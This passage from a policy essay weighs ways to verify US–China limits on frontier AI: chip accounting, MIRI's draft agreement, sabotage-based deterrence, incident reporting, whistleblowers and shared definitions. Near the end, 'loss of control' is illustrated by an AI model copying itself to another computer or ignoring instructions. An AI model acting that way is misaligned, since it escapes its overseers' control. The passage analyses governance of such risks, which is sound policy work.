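A few hidden chips would therefore be of little use for a banned training run, but a thousand could reach the limit within a month. That many would fit in an ordinary-looking building, so inspectors would need good records of how many chips factories had made and where the chips had gone. Smugglers have already made those records less reliable.

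Better algorithms would also let developers do more with the same number of operations, so MIRI's draft restricts some AI research. Those restrictions would be harder to enforce, because a few researchers could develop a new method almost anywhere, while inspectors can find a data centre by its power supply. MIRI concedes that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

*Superintelligence Strategy* asks for the least cooperation. It argues that a country close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through covert action or cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps through bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think fear of sabotage could keep every country from trying. They also recommend making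 the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from cities.

This plan doesn't require a treaty, but it depends on very good intelligence. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas an AI project might become dangerous gradually or through an improvement that outsiders can't see. A government could act too late for deterrence to work, or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and attack a nuclear power without cause. Training runs also fail for innocent reasons, and a country that expects sabotage may blame its rival. The incident channel could help if each government believed the other's denial.

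### Whether trust or verification comes first

Some supporters of dialogue argue, much as Bohr did, that no government will admit inspectors from a country it deeply distrusts, so they want scientists and officials to get to know each other first. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, describes an informal network of think tanks and universities where American and Chinese experts already discuss the dangers of AI. MIRI argues instead that an agreement has to rest on verification, because neither government will rely on the other's promises.

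The simple race model from earlier supports MIRI on one point. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of noticing in time that the other is racing, restraint requires trust of at least 0.4. If inspections raise that chance to 90 per cent, the threshold falls to just under 0.1, so two governments that trusted each other very little could both hold back. Contact that raised trust from 0.1 to 0.3 but left the chance of detection at 50 per cent would not be enough, because the threshold would still be 0.4.

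But the model assumes that inspectors can get in. A government that expects inspections to expose secrets worth 3 to it will refuse them however well they work, because mutual restraint is worth only 2 more to it than a mutual race. Suppose its engineers help design the equipment, learn exactly what it records, and conclude that the secrets exposed would be worth only 1. The government now has a reason to accept inspections, even if it is no more confident that its rival will keep the agreement.

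This suggests that contact could have a narrower purpose than making the two countries friends. Engineers could work on instruments that both sides understand while their governments remain suspicious. During the Cold War, the seismologists in Kazakhstan built some personal trust before they gained access, while the weapons scientists built it afterwards.

Work on verification can also start before anyone has agreed on a limit. Reliable ways to count chips or check a training run may take years to develop, and governments could want them within weeks in a crisis. If the two governments exchange testing methods in the official dialogue, as The Straits Times reports Bessent expected, that would be a modest start. Caixin's article suggests that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because incident reports come only after something has gone wrong.

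### Whether the talks are for show

Some critics in Washington think Beijing uses AI talks to appear responsible, complain about export controls and gain time for its companies to catch up. They can point out that an incident channel is not much use if one side stops answering when relations get worse. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

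People who favour talks reply that the Lima statement came only six months after the unproductive meeting in Geneva. They also argue that governments can learn from a meeting even if the other side came partly for publicity. An official who refuses to define a serious incident, for example, reveals where the difficulty lies. Washington also has an interest in appearances, since Trump called for cooperation on AI while resisting limits on it.

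The critics are right that attending talks is weak evidence of good intentions, since both governments can easily send delegations and neither has had to give up a model or a data centre. This is a reason to ask for specific commitments rather than to stop meeting. The United States would lose much by talking only if it made concessions in advance, such as relaxing chip controls or delaying its own safety work.

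A government that used the channel to report an embarrassing accident would be sending a credible signal, because it could have kept quiet. A few prompt reports of that kind from Beijing, later confirmed by other evidence, would be better evidence of its intentions than another communiqué. The same is true of Washington, though either government would hesitate to share details of a discovery as dangerous as the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography.

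### What ordinary ties would add to a verified deal

Checks on chips and data centres would miss some violations, and people inside a secret project might report some of these. An engineer who discovers a forbidden training run needs to know whom to tell and to trust that person to protect their identity. Former classmates or co-authors abroad may be easier to approach than an inspectorate. MIRI's draft includes protection for whistleblowers, so it doesn't rely on technical checks alone.

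Governments shouldn't count on friendly contacts to reveal secret programmes. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet a defector revealed its scale only 17 years after the ban on such weapons. Friendly contacts would also put innocent people at risk if security services came to see every foreign colleague as a possible channel for leaks.

Shared vocabulary is less dramatic but probably more dependable. The White House said that both governments had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting uses "artificial intelligence". That difference is harmless, but confusion over "loss of control" would be dangerous. One government might use the phrase for a model that had copied itself to another computer, and the other for any model that ignored an instruction. A government would then miss reports it wanted,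 or receive so many that nobody read them. Researchers who have compared their definitions, as the Brookings–Tsinghua group has, can spot such problems before an emergency.

Ordinary ties also show people what normal activity looks like, which makes unusual activity easier to notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission. He found that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The silence looked suspicious to him because those physicists had published freely before the war. He was right, but his conclusion encouraged the Soviet Union to build its own bomb.

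Knowing what is normal can also prevent false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is running a forbidden project, and that monitoring would raise an alarm 80 per cent of the time if the project existed and 10 per cent of the time if it didn't. An alarm would then mean only about a 30 per cent chance of a violation. If people who knew the rival's industry could explain most of the innocent cases and cut the false alarm rate to 2 per cent, an alarm would mean about a 68 per cent chance. Under a policy like the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, that change could affect whether a state asks for an explanation or sabotages a data centre.

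This knowledge has to be recent. An engineer who left Beijing in 2019 may still have useful friends there but no longer know how much power a typical data centre uses or which teams publish their work. Inspectors could collect some of this information after an agreement, but at first they would know little about what had been normal before it.
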